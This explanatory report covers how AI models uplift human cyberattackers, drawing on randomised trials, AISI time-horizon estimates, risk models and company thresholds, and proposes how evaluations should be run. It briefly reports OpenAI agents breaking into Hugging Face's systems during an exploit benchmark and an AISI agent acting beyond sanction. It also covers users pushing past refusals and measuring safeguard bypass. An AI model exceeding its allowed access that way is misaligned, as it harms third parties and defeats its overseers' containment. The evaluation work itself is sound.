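Tests of models working alone don't measure how much they help a human attacker. To measure this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND, a research institute, to run a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half of the participants used AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found mostly statistically insignificant uplift.

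On the easiest attack, AI access raised completion by 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though that result could also be due to chance. AI helped most on the first questions, which suggests that it helped novices get started more than it helped them with later steps. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial can't show how much a model would help someone who was close to succeeding.

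Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift under the companies' safeguards at the time, as the definition requires. Uplift might have been higher without those safeguards.

The models in the trial soon became outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process froze. They didn't repeat the trial with novices, so they have no new uplift figure, but someone who could install Claude Code would probably now finish attacks that almost no participant finished in eight hours.

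A newer trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. The researchers paired 40 people by penetration-testing experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to test a copy of the same network. The agent was Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised work.

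| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested something outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The uplift for reaching internal systems was 50 percentage points. The comparison group had ordinary hacking tools but no AI, so this figure measures the uplift from having a model at all and doesn't show whether this model gives more uplift than its rivals.

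How well the agent did alone depends heavily on the measure. It never got into the internal network, though most of the testers who used it did. It also scored more points than the average person using it, so someone comparing only points might conclude that the people added nothing. An evaluator who tested only the agent would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with it, although Yu and colleagues ran it alone only once.

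It is also unclear who gains most. RAND's results hint that novices do. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, experienced teams gained a lot from the agents and less skilled teams did worse with them. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed in other ways. RAND's participants also used chatbots, and experience may matter more when directing an agent.

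### How AISI tests models

Human trials take months, so AISI also uses tests that it can repeat for each new model. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete on its own with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow roughly sixfold in a year, rather than less than threefold.

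The time horizon is easier to interpret than a benchmark percentage because it is measured in hours of expert work that an attacker would otherwise have to do or buy. It still doesn't measure uplift, since the attacker may have another model with nearly the same horizon. AISI's estimate also assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and strong models can keep making progress well past such a limit.

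For GPT-5.5, AISI combined shorter tasks with simulated networks that require a series of steps, and also tested the safeguards, so the evaluation covers both ability and policy (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). But the simulated networks may soon be too easy. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond. This would be more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

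### Risk models

A success rate on one task doesn't show how much damage attackers would do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate that damage with nine models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model calculates the expected damage in a year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers estimate every factor without AI and then with it.

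An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If an attacker has a 90% chance of reaching a server, a 10% chance of exploiting it, and an 80% chance of getting the data out, the whole attack has a 7.2% chance of success. A model that raises the chance of exploiting the server to 50% raises the total to 36%, but a model that makes reaching the server certain raises it only to 8%. This is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack.

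The calculation is different when an attacker has two independent ways in and needs only one to work. If stolen passwords work 50% of the time and an exploit works 20% of the time, at least one of them works 60% of the time. The exploit therefore adds 10 percentage points to this attacker's chance of success, compared with 20 for an attacker who has no passwords.

Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as a ratio of success rates, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts the same as one from 40% to 80%. In percentage points, the first is a rise of 1 and the second a rise of 40. They also measure "volume uplift", the growth in the number of attacks, which a success rate doesn't capture. If a model made each attack no more likely to succeed but led twice as many people to try, the harm would roughly double.

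The models estimated that the best AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used an AI model playing five imaginary experts, with one human checking the answers. In the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

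Linking test results to harm also takes judgement. Experts had to estimate, for instance, how much the number of ransomware gangs would change if an AI model could solve a certain benchmark task. The risk models still help show where people disagree. Someone who thinks that exploits are rarely the bottleneck can assign a high probability to that step and see how little a better AI model then matters.

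### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI and Google have each set levels of hacking ability at which a model needs extra protection. Neither company bases its levels on one particular step between finding a flaw and carrying out an attack.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to larger hacking operations, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also reaches "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

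Google has one cyber level. A model reaches it when its help with high-impact attacks is enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a third approach, from another developer, that specifies both the attacker and the baseline.

| Threshold | Step it measures | Attacker | Compared with |
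|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Finding and exploiting flaws together, or a whole operation | Not named | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding unknown flaws and building working exploits, or a whole attack | The model alone | Not stated |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | None; it measures the added harm | Not named | No generative AI |
| Developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Finding valuable new flaws and automating exploits | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Other public research and tools |

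Google's level is closer to the definition of uplift, but laboratory tests can't measure it directly, because expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and what they want. OpenAI's levels are easier to test, but a model could reach one while adding little to what attackers already had, or fall short of one while adding a lot.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, also argues that the High level requires "automating", but AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can work alone. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, for example, people with the agent usually reached internal systems and the agent by itself did not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, is slightly better because its middle tier specifies a type of attacker. That tier covers "substantial capability uplift to small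 organizations", though the examples still concern automation.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, mainly because of its benchmark results and its attacks on a browser and an operating system. Two targets may not amount to the "many" in the threshold, and Irregular drew a more cautious conclusion from its own tests. The decision still seems reasonable as a precaution, because one round of testing can miss what a model could do with more time or better tools. But it doesn't establish how much Astra would help an attacker who already had the next best model.

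### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation meant to guide restrictions should report success separately for each step: finding the flaw, proving it, gaining a primitive and building a working exploit. A combined score can't show which step to restrict. For each step, the evaluation should name the best alternative to the assistant and run it on the same targets with the same budget.

Targets should have their standard defences on, because defences can change both the success rates and the gaps between models, as they did in ExploitGym. Results without defences are still useful for old or badly configured systems, so evaluators should report both sets of results.

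Tests should use flaws that became public after the models' training ended. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a model succeeded through skill or memory, as with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new flaws, and they have to keep the unpatched ones secret.

Costs should include failed attempts, because an attacker pays for those too. Evaluators should also report results at several budgets. A model that builds no exploits on a $100 budget may build many on $10,000. A criminal gang might not risk that much on a single target, but a government easily could.

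Evaluators should report every result with safeguards on and off, along with the time and skill testers needed to bypass them. Results with safeguards off apply to someone who has bypassed them or stolen the model, while the others apply to most other users. Evaluators also have to contain the models they test, especially with safeguards off. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running ExploitGym. AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its cyber tests, and has since changed its security.

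None of these trials measured how much defenders lose when a model won't help with exploits. A developer could test this by using Yu and colleagues' matched-pair design with maintainers instead of penetration testers. Each pair would receive the same batch of bug reports, some of them false. One maintainer could use the model for everything, while the other could use it for crashes and patches but not exploits. The evaluators would compare how long each took to identify the serious flaws and how many of their repairs withstood an expert's attack.
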